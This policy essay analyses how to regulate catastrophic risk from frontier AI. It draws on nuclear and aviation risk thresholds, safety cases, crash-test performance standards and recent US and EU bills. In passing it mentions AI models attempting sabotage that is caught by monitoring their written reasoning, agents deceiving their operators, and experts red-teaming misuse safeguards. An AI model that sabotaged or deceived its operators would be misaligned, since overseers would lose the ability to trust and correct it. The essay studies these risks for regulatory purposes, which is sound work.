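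The nuclear figures also exclude deliberate attacks, which are central to AI misuse. The 1986 policy left out sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk, and May describes plant security as extremely difficult to assess with probabilistic methods. The NRC instead covers attacks in separate security rules, which specify the kind of attack a plant must be able to withstand.

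### Aviation's target and its exception for software

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours also came from accident records. Officials started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours, to failures of aircraft systems. They then assumed that about 100 different system failures could destroy an airliner, and divided this rate equally among them. The one-in-a-billion target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

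The number appears in the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance. The regulation itself requires that such a failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single fault, however rare, be able to cause it. Manufacturers check their designs much as nuclear analysts do, by combining the failure rates of parts, and they have the same difficulty with causes that disable several parts at once. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The designers had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it, and more than 110 people died.

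Regulators judge software by how the manufacturer developed it rather than by the billion-hour figure, because nobody can measure a software failure rate that low, as Butler and Finelli showed. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst harm a malfunction could do. The top level has 71 objectives, and the level for software that could cause only minor trouble has 26. At the top level, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, have independent staff check much of the work, and show that tests have exercised each condition in each decision the program makes. DO-178C states that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate.

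This process has an excellent record in airliners, but it depends on people judging the danger correctly at the start. In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor on each plane gave it wrong readings. The software worked as specified, but Boeing had rated such a malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds.

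Aviation's numerical standard works for parts whose failures engineers can count, in machines whose accidents investigators examine one by one, so it does not prove that such a standard would work for AI. A frontier model is software, and for software aviation regulators accept evidence about development instead of a measured failure rate. DO-178C would not transfer easily either, since training produces a model's behaviour and engineers cannot trace each of its billions of weights to a written requirement. Levy and Perl's scheme for statistical certification of AI avoids that problem only by restricting the range of inputs. Aviation is still a useful precedent for treating parts of one system differently. For instance, a regulator could set a numerical limit on how often a server's shutdown switch fails without claiming to have one for the model.

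### Risk thresholds and risk models for AI

The main proposal for a numerical AI limit is Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider this more principled than a limit on capabilities, because it concerns the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds is close to the NRC's arrangement, in which a health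 objective justifies a more practical limit on core damage. But nobody can yet calculate how a model's score on a virology test relates to deaths, as the NRC can roughly do for core damage.

Later work has tried to supply the missing calculation. Ziosi and colleagues point to two 2025 proposals, from Wisakanto and colleagues and from Campos and colleagues, that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. The EU's Code of Practice also asks developers to define what risk they would accept. But even the first of the NRC's three questions is hard to answer. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The calculated risk leaves out any scenario that is not on the list, however likely it is.

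Cybercrime is the most promising place to start, because past attacks can be counted. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each stage and the damage, first without AI and then with it. Experts judged how an AI model's score on hacking benchmarks would change these quantities, and the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses instead of a single figure. AI generally made the modelled attacks more effective. But the link between a benchmark score and a real attack is still a matter of opinion, though it is now expressed as a range.

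Estimates of biological risk rely almost entirely on opinion. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. It fell to 0.4% if that ability came with screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models. Individual answers varied widely. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach this ability only after 2030, but tests soon afterwards suggested that a model released in April 2025 already had it.

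These medians show how a calculated limit might work. Under the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 per model-year, 20 models could together add up to 0.2 percentage points of risk per year. By the experts' medians, AI would add 1.2 points without the extra protections and 0.1 with them, so the models would comply only with the protections. That result would depend on a survey whose participants had just misjudged the speed of AI progress by years.

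### How doubt multiplies along a chain

An estimate can be much more uncertain than any of its parts. For example, an analyst might want the yearly probability that someone causes an epidemic with a certain model's help, but be able to estimate each of three steps only to within a factor of ten.

1. Between 1 and 10 groups a year make a serious attempt using the model.
2. The model gives a group decisive help between 1% and 10% of the time.
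3. A group with that help succeeds between 0.1% and 1% of the time.

Multiplying the lowest figures for the three steps gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 100. Tenfold uncertainty at each step therefore produces thousandfold uncertainty in the result, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 falls within that range.

That is the extreme case, because the analyst would have to be wrong in the same direction every time. If each range covers 90% of the analyst's uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is about 54-fold, from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 430, which still includes the limit. But the errors may well not be independent. Someone who underestimates how determined attackers are will probably guess too low at all three steps.

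The regulator must also decide which figure in the range to compare with the limit. The NRC uses the mean. In this example, the mean is about 1 in 1,500 if the errors are independent. That is roughly twice the midpoint of about 1 in 3,200, because the high values in the range raise the mean. With the same evidence, a developer could claim to comply by reporting the bottom of the range but not by reporting the mean.

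### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

If the experts are right that the risk of a deadly epidemic was already 0.3% a year, no developer could keep the total below 1 in 10,000. A workable limit would have to apply to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging models with openly available weights by their marginal risk. A model that repeats dangerous instructions already available through a web search adds little risk.

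Calculating a model's marginal risk requires deciding what the world would look like without it, which is difficult. Suppose that ten developers release models in turn, and each raises the risk by 10% over the level just before its release. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total risk has grown to 2.6 times its original level. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows a similar comparison, since the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That is reasonable for a single company, because holding back alone might achieve little, but if every company does it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

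A regulator could instead use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. Increases in risk from successive models would then add up, but the tenth developer might fail because of risks its competitors had already created, and blocking its model would barely reduce them. A better approach, based on aviation's method, would be to limit the industry's total risk and divide that allowance among the sources. The regulator would then have to decide how to share the allowance between existing and new models, and how to treat models from abroad.

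### Safety cases

Developers can also present a calculation as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) adapts the idea to AI. It proposes that a developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

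*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer and a different group of colleagues, shows how a safety case could include a numerical estimate of risk. A hypothetical developer pays experts to attack its safeguards and records how much effort they need. It uses that measurement to model how many would-be attackers would give up, and from this estimates the remaining risk. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release. An assessor can challenge any of these steps, which gives them much more to examine than a probability alone would. They could argue, for instance, that the hired experts were less skilled than real attackers.

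A safety case can be badly wrong if its author has already decided that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Those responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An AI regulator would need assessors who are free to reject an argument and have enough access to find its gaps. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come close to this, but METR has no power to stop a release.

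### What a weak estimate is good for

Supporters of quantitative risk assessment can accept all these uncertainties and still want the calculation, because the alternative is usually an estimate that nobody writes down. In 1987, the NRC's advisory committee acknowledged a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk, but thought regulators and industry would make more balanced and consistent decisions with the numbers than without them.

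The first large reactor study supports the committee, because its probabilities were unreliable but it drew attention to the kind of accident that later happened. The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Three years later a review group found that it had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators misread what was happening.

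A developer can also use a weak estimate to make some spending decisions. In the three-step example, a safeguard that halves the chance of decisive help halves the total risk, whatever the other two figures are. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth between $5 million and $5 billion a year. The developer should clearly buy it for $1 million and clearly not for $10 billion. Within that range, the estimate is too imprecise to settle the decision, but it shows which step most needs better evidence.

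Such an estimate is much less suitable for licensing than for choosing between safeguards. A developer choosing between safeguards has good reason to want an unbiased figure, whereas one that needs a licence has reason to pick assumptions from the favourable end of each range. A regulator could limit this by prescribing the method and some of the inputs, but it would then be enforcing its own guesses. The advisory committee's division of labour seems better suited to frontier AI. The regulator would calculate the risk for a sample of models, publish the range, and use it to decide whether the rules for all developers were strict enough. Developers would have to comply with those rules and could not gain a licence by producing a low estimate.

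## Whether a required test is a performance standard or a design standard

If regulators keep calculated risk out of licensing decisions, most of their rules for frontier AI will depend on tests. A rule that requires a test may be a performance standard, a design standard or neither, depending on what the developer remains free to choose. A performance standard has to let the developer choose how to build the model and its protections, but it can fully prescribe how the developer must show that they are good enough. Under OMB's stricter definition, in Circular A-119, a performance standard should at least include the criteria for verifying compliance.

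### Five ways to require a test

Suppose a regulator fears that models will help people make dangerous viruses. It could write a virology test and use it in several ways, or it could leave the testing to the developer.

| Arrangement | Example | Freedom over the product | Freedom over the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | No model may go on sale if it scores 40% or more on the regulator's test | Full, as long as the model passes | None |
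| Report only | The developer must run the regulator's test and publish the score | Full | None |
| Trigger | A model that scores 40% or more must have a stated input filter | Full below 40%, little above it | None |
| Own tests | The developer must devise, run and document its own virology tests | Full, unless the developer commits itself to a limit | Wide |
| Discretionary approval | The regulator looks at whatever evidence it wants and decides | Unknown until the regulator decides | Unknown until the regulator asks |

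A pass mark is a performance standard in form. The developer can get the model's score below 40% by leaving virology papers out of the training data, training the model to refuse, or releasing a smaller model, and the regulator doesn't need to care which method it uses.

A duty to report the score is neither a performance standard nor a design standard, because it requires no particular result and prescribes nothing about the model. In Circular A-4, OMB puts such duties among "informational measures", which it suggests when a market works badly because people lack information. One of its examples is a government system for testing and rating products, which could be "mandatory or voluntary". Montgomery and colleagues likewise place disclosure rules outside the spectrum from performance standards to design standards.

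Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced AI system. The bill sets no minimum score for these systems. Its stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions about regulation.

Publishing results can still change products. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, rates cars but cannot ban them. In 2012 it began testing crashes in which only the outer front edge of the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened that side. The institute later tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

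Ratings of AI models would probably have less influence on catastrophic risk than crash ratings have on car safety. Car buyers care about crash ratings because they will be in the car. Most victims of an engineered epidemic would not have helped choose the model that contributed to it, and a business customer might prefer a model that is good at virology. OMB justifies informational measures as a remedy for a lack of information, but the main problem here is that the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

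When a test serves as a trigger, it only determines which models a second rule applies to. For example, a score of 40% might trigger the second rule. That rule is a design standard if it requires the developer to install a specified filter, a performance standard if it requires the model's safeguards to withstand 200 hours of expert attack, and management-based regulation if it requires the developer to write a risk plan.

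A rule that requires developers to devise their own tests is also management-based regulation. An inspector can check that a developer ran the tests it had planned. A legislature can also require the tests to be "rigorous" or "state of the art", but then someone has to judge whether they are, and the developer and the inspector may reasonably disagree.

Discretionary approval could be any of these. An agency that announces it will approve every model below 40% has set a pass mark, while one that rejects every model without a certain filter has an unwritten design standard. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology comments on a proposed federal blueprint. It also warns that approval before release would constrain developers only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI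 testing office. An agency with too few staff would have to delay models it had not examined or let them through.

### Crash tests as a model

Car crash tests are a clear example of a performance standard that specifies its own test. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required the federal government to set minimum standards for vehicle performance that provide "objective criteria". Regulators then required new cars to protect people in the front seats in a 30-mph crash into a barrier, even if they weren't wearing seat belts. Airbags, which were still in development, were the obvious way to comply.

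The manufacturers sued, and in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the government could demand technology they had not yet perfected. But the court sent the rule back because the specification for the test dummy defined features such as neck flexibility too loosely. Two dummies that both met the specification could give different readings in the same crash. The court took "objective" to mean that identical test conditions must produce identical results, and that results must be determined by instrument readings rather than people's opinions. The government had to define the dummy properly before it could enforce the requirement, and it published a detailed specification in 1973.

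The current limit on head injury shows why so much has to be fixed. Sensors in the dummy's head record its acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), and a formula turns the record into a head injury criterion:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × A^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are two moments, in seconds, and A is the average acceleration between them. The tester picks the two moments, no more than 15 milliseconds apart, that give the highest result. The limit for a dummy the size of an average man is 700, and a steady 74 g for 15 milliseconds would just reach it. A different neck or a lower speed would change the result. A car at 35 mph has 36% more energy to absorb than one at 30 mph. If manufacturers could choose their own dummies and speeds, results for different cars would not be comparable.

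A manufacturer can still decide how to build the car. In the late 1980s, some manufacturers met the rule with airbags and others with seat belts that fastened themselves. Congress ended this choice in 1991 by requiring airbags, which added a design standard to the crash test. US manufacturers certify their own cars and can use any evidence of compliance they can defend, though the government buys a sample of cars and runs the official test on them.

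### When a narrow test dictates the design

In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), an injured passenger argued that General Motors should have fitted an airbag. The court held that federal law barred the claim, because a jury award would in effect have required airbags when the federal standard let manufacturers choose. The judges doubted that the line between performance and design standards was clear, likening a rule about seeing in the dark to a rule requiring headlights, but they still protected the manufacturer's freedom over the product.

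The headlight comparison is persuasive because in 1988 lights were the only practical way to see in the dark. A test dictates the design whenever only one design can pass it. It can also push every manufacturer towards the same design without ruling out other designs. For years, the official dummy in frontal crash tests was the size of an average man, and one test left it unbelted. Protecting that dummy at 30 mph took a powerful airbag, although no rule explicitly required one. The government estimates that between 1990 and 2008 airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children or small adults. In 2000, the government added tests with smaller dummies.

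Defenders of prescribed tests reply that a rule can specify how a firm must prove compliance and still let it choose the product's design. An infrared alternative to headlights could pass a visibility test as soon as it was ready, without a change in the rule or an exemption. Montgomery and colleagues note that agencies sometimes soften design standards with equivalency clauses, which allow other means of achieving the same goal. But Montgomery and colleagues expect less innovation under these clauses than under a true performance standard, because a firm has to find an alternative and cannot be sure that the regulator will accept it.

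This reply works for a visibility test because someone could pass it without lights. It is much weaker when only one technology can produce what the test measures. Whether an AI test leaves the product's design open therefore depends on how many different protections could pass it.

### What decides the question for AI tests

The 40% limit leaves a developer much more choice if the regulator tests the complete service that customers use than if it tests the model alone, although the wording of the rule may hardly differ. A developer can pass a test of the complete service by training the model to refuse, screening conversations with classifiers, checking customers' identities or combining these. If the regulator turns the classifiers off and tests the model alone, only changes to the model itself will help.

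Testing the complete service does not help a developer that publishes its model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so a regulator would reasonably want to test it without them. A developer of open-weight models would have fewer ways to pass than a competitor that keeps its model on its own servers. The difference in danger may justify this, but the rule would still favour one way of distributing models over another.

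Some tests also assume that models work in a particular way. Suppose a rule requires that someone reading a model's written reasoning can detect 95% of its attempts at sabotage. The rule specifies a result and leaves the training method to the developer. But a model that reasoned in internal numbers and wrote nothing down could not pass, however safe it was, so in practice the rule would require models to reason in readable text. Some safety researchers would welcome that, but it is a design requirement, and a regulator that wants it should defend it as one.

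The repeatability that the court required in *Chrysler* depends partly on the length of the test. Suppose a model has a 38% chance of answering each question on a virology test correctly. On a 300-question test, it would exceed a 40% limit by chance about a quarter of the time. With 3,000 questions, it would do so only about 1% of the time. The regulator would also have to specify which software tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, just as the car rules specify the dummy and the speed.

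Expert attacks on safeguards are much harder to standardise. A team that has spent 200 hours attacking a model cannot repeat the test under identical conditions, because it has learned from the first attempt, and a different team would have different skills. The AI tests most likely to satisfy the *Chrysler* court are fixed sets of questions with automatic grading, which are also the easiest to tune a model to pass. The ruling interprets the vehicle safety law and does not bind an AI regulator. But if Congress used the words "objective criteria" in an AI law, a developer that failed a test by human experts would have a good argument for overturning the result.

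A fixed AI test is therefore a performance standard in substance as well as form when it covers the complete service, several kinds of protection can pass it, and repeated runs give consistent results. Even then, it requires only a score, and no evidence comparable to that behind crash tests connects the score to catastrophe. Researchers based the head injury formula partly on experiments with human cadavers, and they can compare crash tests with thousands of real accidents every year.

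### What existing laws require

So far, legislators have mostly left the choice of tests to developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by having developers implement and publish safety frameworks.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and combines several kinds of rule. Signatories must evaluate their models with methods that are at least state of the art, but they choose the methods. They must also define measurable tiers of risk and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This works like a pass mark, except that the developer sets it and decides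 whether the model has met it. The chapter also lists specific security protections for model weights but lets signatories substitute others that achieve the same objectives, so this part is a design standard with an equivalency clause.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that one company promises in its framework to withhold any model that scores 40% or more on a virology test, while another promises only to "consider" the score. If both release a model that scores 45%, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine of up to $1 million. A company can loosen its promises later if it publishes the new version and a justification. Because SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their promises, it gives them a reason to keep those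 promises vague.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This rule was about the outcome and specified no number or test, so a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor have since replaced it with duties much like California's, and the law will take effect in January 2027. The change gave developers more certainty about what they had to do, but it removed New York's only clause that dealt directly with how dangerous a released model may be.

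California's new SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from the privacy association IAPP. Such an organisation might use a fixed test, review the developer's own tests or simply form an opinion, so requiring an outside assessor does not determine whether the standard is a performance standard or a design standard.

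The federal government's arrangement is formally voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that calls on developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to the two sponsors of a House bill in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A test that a developer may decline and that has no required result would be an informational measure under Circular A-4.

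In practice, the administration has more power than that. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government is in effect licensing models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that requires approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer that expects the government to block its model if it declines a review is not really free to decline, so "discretionary approval" is the more accurate label.

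### What the bills in Congress would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would have to publish frameworks with the thresholds they use to judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, and could be liable for up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft works the same way as SB 53 but has a larger penalty.

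The draft and the state laws both define catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws count only harm from a single incident, a condition the draft did not include. Under the draft, a model that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents could therefore meet the definition. Developers write their thresholds around the definition, so a small change in it can alter what they test for.

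In July, the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores the single-incident condition. All frontier developers must publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. Large developers must also write a framework that sets their own thresholds and hire an auditor every year to check whether they have followed it. The auditor does not have to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough.

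That task goes to independent verification organisations, which the very largest developers must hire. These organisations assess whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk once the probability and size of each are taken into account. This is a performance standard for the whole danger, but without a number or a fixed test. If B is the value of the benefits, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause, a natural reading is that a model is acceptable if

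B > p × L.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A model with benefits of $20 billion a year would be acceptable with up to a 2% yearly chance of causing it, which is 200 times the earlier example limit of 1 in 10,000. A model with benefits of $1 billion a year could carry a risk of only 0.1%. Weighing benefits against risks is sensible in principle, and regulators do it routinely. But the most useful models may also be the most dangerous, and a developer could improve its case by estimating the benefits more generously.

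Each verifier must also submit a plan proposing its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and a Commerce Department official licenses the verifier if the plan is adequate. Verifiers' plans could differ, so the same model might pass with one verifier and fail with another. The *Chrysler* court would not have accepted that in a car standard. Differing plans also give developers a reason to look for a lenient verifier, as builders in New Zealand could look for a lenient certifier.

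To discourage leniency, the bill requires the official to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard. But it would be hard to establish that a model falls short unless a disaster occurs. A verifier can also keep its licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so it has an incentive to list every weakness it can think of.

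The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. This power is discretionary, but it reverses the usual assumption, because developers don't need permission to release a model and the government has to show why it should stop them. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues report that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

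The SAFE AI Act would give the government much more control over both AI models and how their safety is proven. Its sponsors promise required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Under the discussion draft that followed, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and government evaluators working inside AI companies would test each model before the company used or released it. Depending on what the government wrote, these could be performance standards, such as "the service must withstand 200 hours of attack", or design standards, such as "the service must have an input filter".

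The draft would also let CAISI limit the pace of AI development by requiring companies to specify, and keep to, "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. A bound on capabilities limits a result, if someone can measure them well enough, while a bound on inputs such as computing power limits the means. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which prescribes conduct. Hashim and colleagues think that these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. A separate clause would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That clause applies to harm itself and lets developers choose how to design their models and how to show that they are safe, but it takes effect only after the damage.

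Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the assessments. Requiring a licence does not make the Act a performance standard or a design standard. If the regulator had to approve every model that met published criteria, those criteria would be the standard. Otherwise, the standard would be the regulator's judgement.

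In October, Senator Maria Cantwell released principles for another approach, but no legislative text. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for safeguards and risk management, and that the government and outside groups would test models continuously. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators. The principles leave open what would happen to a model that did badly.

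The table classifies the main provisions, using the July text for the FRONTIER Act.

| Provision | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: model evaluations | Own tests | Signatories choose the methods, which must be state of the art |
| EU code: acceptance of risk | Own tests, with a self-set pass mark | The developer defines the tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU code: security of weights | Design standard with an equivalency clause | The code lists protections but accepts equally effective ones |
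| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: frameworks | Own tests (management-based) | The developer sets the thresholds and must keep its promises |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: reports on new models | Report only, using the developer's own tests | The developer must disclose its assessments, whatever they show |
| SB 813: outside assessment | Undecided | The type of standard depends on how the assessors judge a model |
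| June 2026 federal framework | Report only on paper, discretionary approval in practice | Review is voluntary, but the government has forced models off the market |
| Great American AI Act: frameworks | Own tests (management-based) | The developer sets and publishes its thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act: frameworks and audits | Own tests (management-based) | The auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework |
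| FRONTIER Act: independent verification | Performance objective without a fixed test | Benefits must outweigh risk, and each verifier proposes its own methods |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Discretionary restriction | The government must find an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act draft: government standards and tests | Undecided | The government could require a result or a particular safeguard |
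| SAFE AI Act draft: limits on development | Mixed | Capability is a result, while inputs and human oversight are means |
| SAFE AI Act draft: liability | Outcome rule | The developer pays for harm and chooses how to avoid it |
| MONITOR Act: licence | Discretionary approval | Published criteria could turn it into a performance or design standard |

None of these provisions contains a fixed test with a published pass mark, which would be the closest equivalent to a car crash test. An agency might eventually write one under the SAFE AI Act draft. Circular A-4 would then require the agency to compare requiring a result with prescribing a safeguard. The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department only 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, whereas the EPA has spent decades refining its engine tests. In that time, the department would probably specify what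 a framework must contain and leave the tests to the developer.

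## How US law allows other standards when measurement is not feasible

Since no AI law yet contains a fixed test with a pass mark, an agency might prefer to prescribe safeguards. Executive Order 12866 leaves room for this by asking for performance objectives only "to the extent feasible", but it does not define the phrase. Congress came closer to a definition in the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, which let the EPA prescribe methods instead of a numerical limit if it first finds that a limit would be unworkable. Neither statute applies to AI, and the cases that interpret them would not bind an AI regulator. The statutes are still useful models because judges have spent decades deciding which reasons for not measuring are good enough.

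### The Clean Air Act's definition of "not feasible"

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covers nearly two hundred hazardous air pollutants, for which the EPA normally has to set numerical emission limits. Under section 112(h) of the Act, which appears in the U.S. Code, the agency may instead set a "design, equipment, work practice, or operational standard" when a limit is not feasible. Lawyers often call all of these work practice standards. Congress defined "not feasible" as either of two situations:

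- The pollutant cannot pass through a stack, duct or similar outlet, or another law rules out using one. Dust from a demolition site, for example, has no outlet where an inspector could put an instrument.
- Measuring emissions from a particular class of sources "is not practicable due to technological and economic limitations".

Congress attached conditions to this power. When the EPA prescribes equipment, it must also require firms to operate and maintain the equipment properly. If a firm shows that another method would cut emissions at least as much, the EPA must allow it. The EPA must also return to a numerical limit whenever one becomes feasible.

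A firm may use an equivalent method only if it can prove that the method is equivalent. Under the EPA's procedure, which J. J. Keller (2022) reproduces, a firm that wants to replace prescribed equipment must collect test data on its alternative and compare them with data on that equipment. This is reasonable when measurement is infeasible only because monitoring thousands of sites would cost too much, since the firm can still run one careful trial. But if nobody can measure the effect of either method, the firm can't make the comparison, and the right to use an alternative is worth very little.

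Section 111(h), in the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources*, contains almost the same exception for new factories and power plants. Under this version, any person may propose an equivalent method, so both a factory owner and the maker of a new filter could apply. The prescribed method must also reflect the best system that the EPA finds "adequately demonstrated".

### Why the EPA needed permission

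Congress added these exceptions in 1977. The 1970 version of the Act authorised only "emission standards" for hazardous pollutants. In 1971 the EPA proposed to ban visible emissions of asbestos from demolition sites, but then concluded that the ban would make many demolitions impossible. Instead, it required contractors to follow certain procedures, such as wetting asbestos insulation and removing it before wrecking a building's load-bearing parts. The EPA called this an emission standard, and prosecutors charged a company with violating it at a site in Detroit.

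The case led to *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that an emission standard had to be a quantitative limit. Justice Rehnquist wrote that the EPA could not turn a regulation into an emission standard merely by calling it one. He pointed to the severe criminal penalties for violating emission standards and to the 1977 amendments, in which Congress had treated work practices as distinct from emission standards. Justice Stevens objected that the majority's reading of the 1970 law gave the EPA an impossible task, because nobody could measure asbestos emissions.

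The amendments solved this problem for the future, though the Senate committee behind them repeated its "strong preference for numerical emission limitations" and expected very few exceptions. The EPA still had to reissue its asbestos rules under the new power, and it reissued many of them in June 1978. More than six years after the decision, the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Amendments to Asbestos Standard* (1984) restored the rest, including a duty to keep removed asbestos wet until it is collected.

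An AI agency could face the same problem. If Congress authorised it to set only "performance standards" for frontier models, a court might well strike down an order to install a particular input filter, even if the agency had good evidence that no performance standard would work. A legislature that expects measurement to fail should therefore say in the statute what the agency may do instead.

### When missing data is not enough

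In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews national air pollution standards, considered the EPA's standards for brick and ceramics kilns. For some ceramics kilns, the EPA had required clean-burning fuels instead of setting an emission limit, saying it lacked the data to calculate one. The court held that this reason was insufficient because the exception applies when measuring emissions is impracticable, and the EPA had found only that it had no measurements. The kilns already burned clean fuels, so the requirement would not have reduced emissions. The court struck down all the kiln standards, most of them on other grounds.

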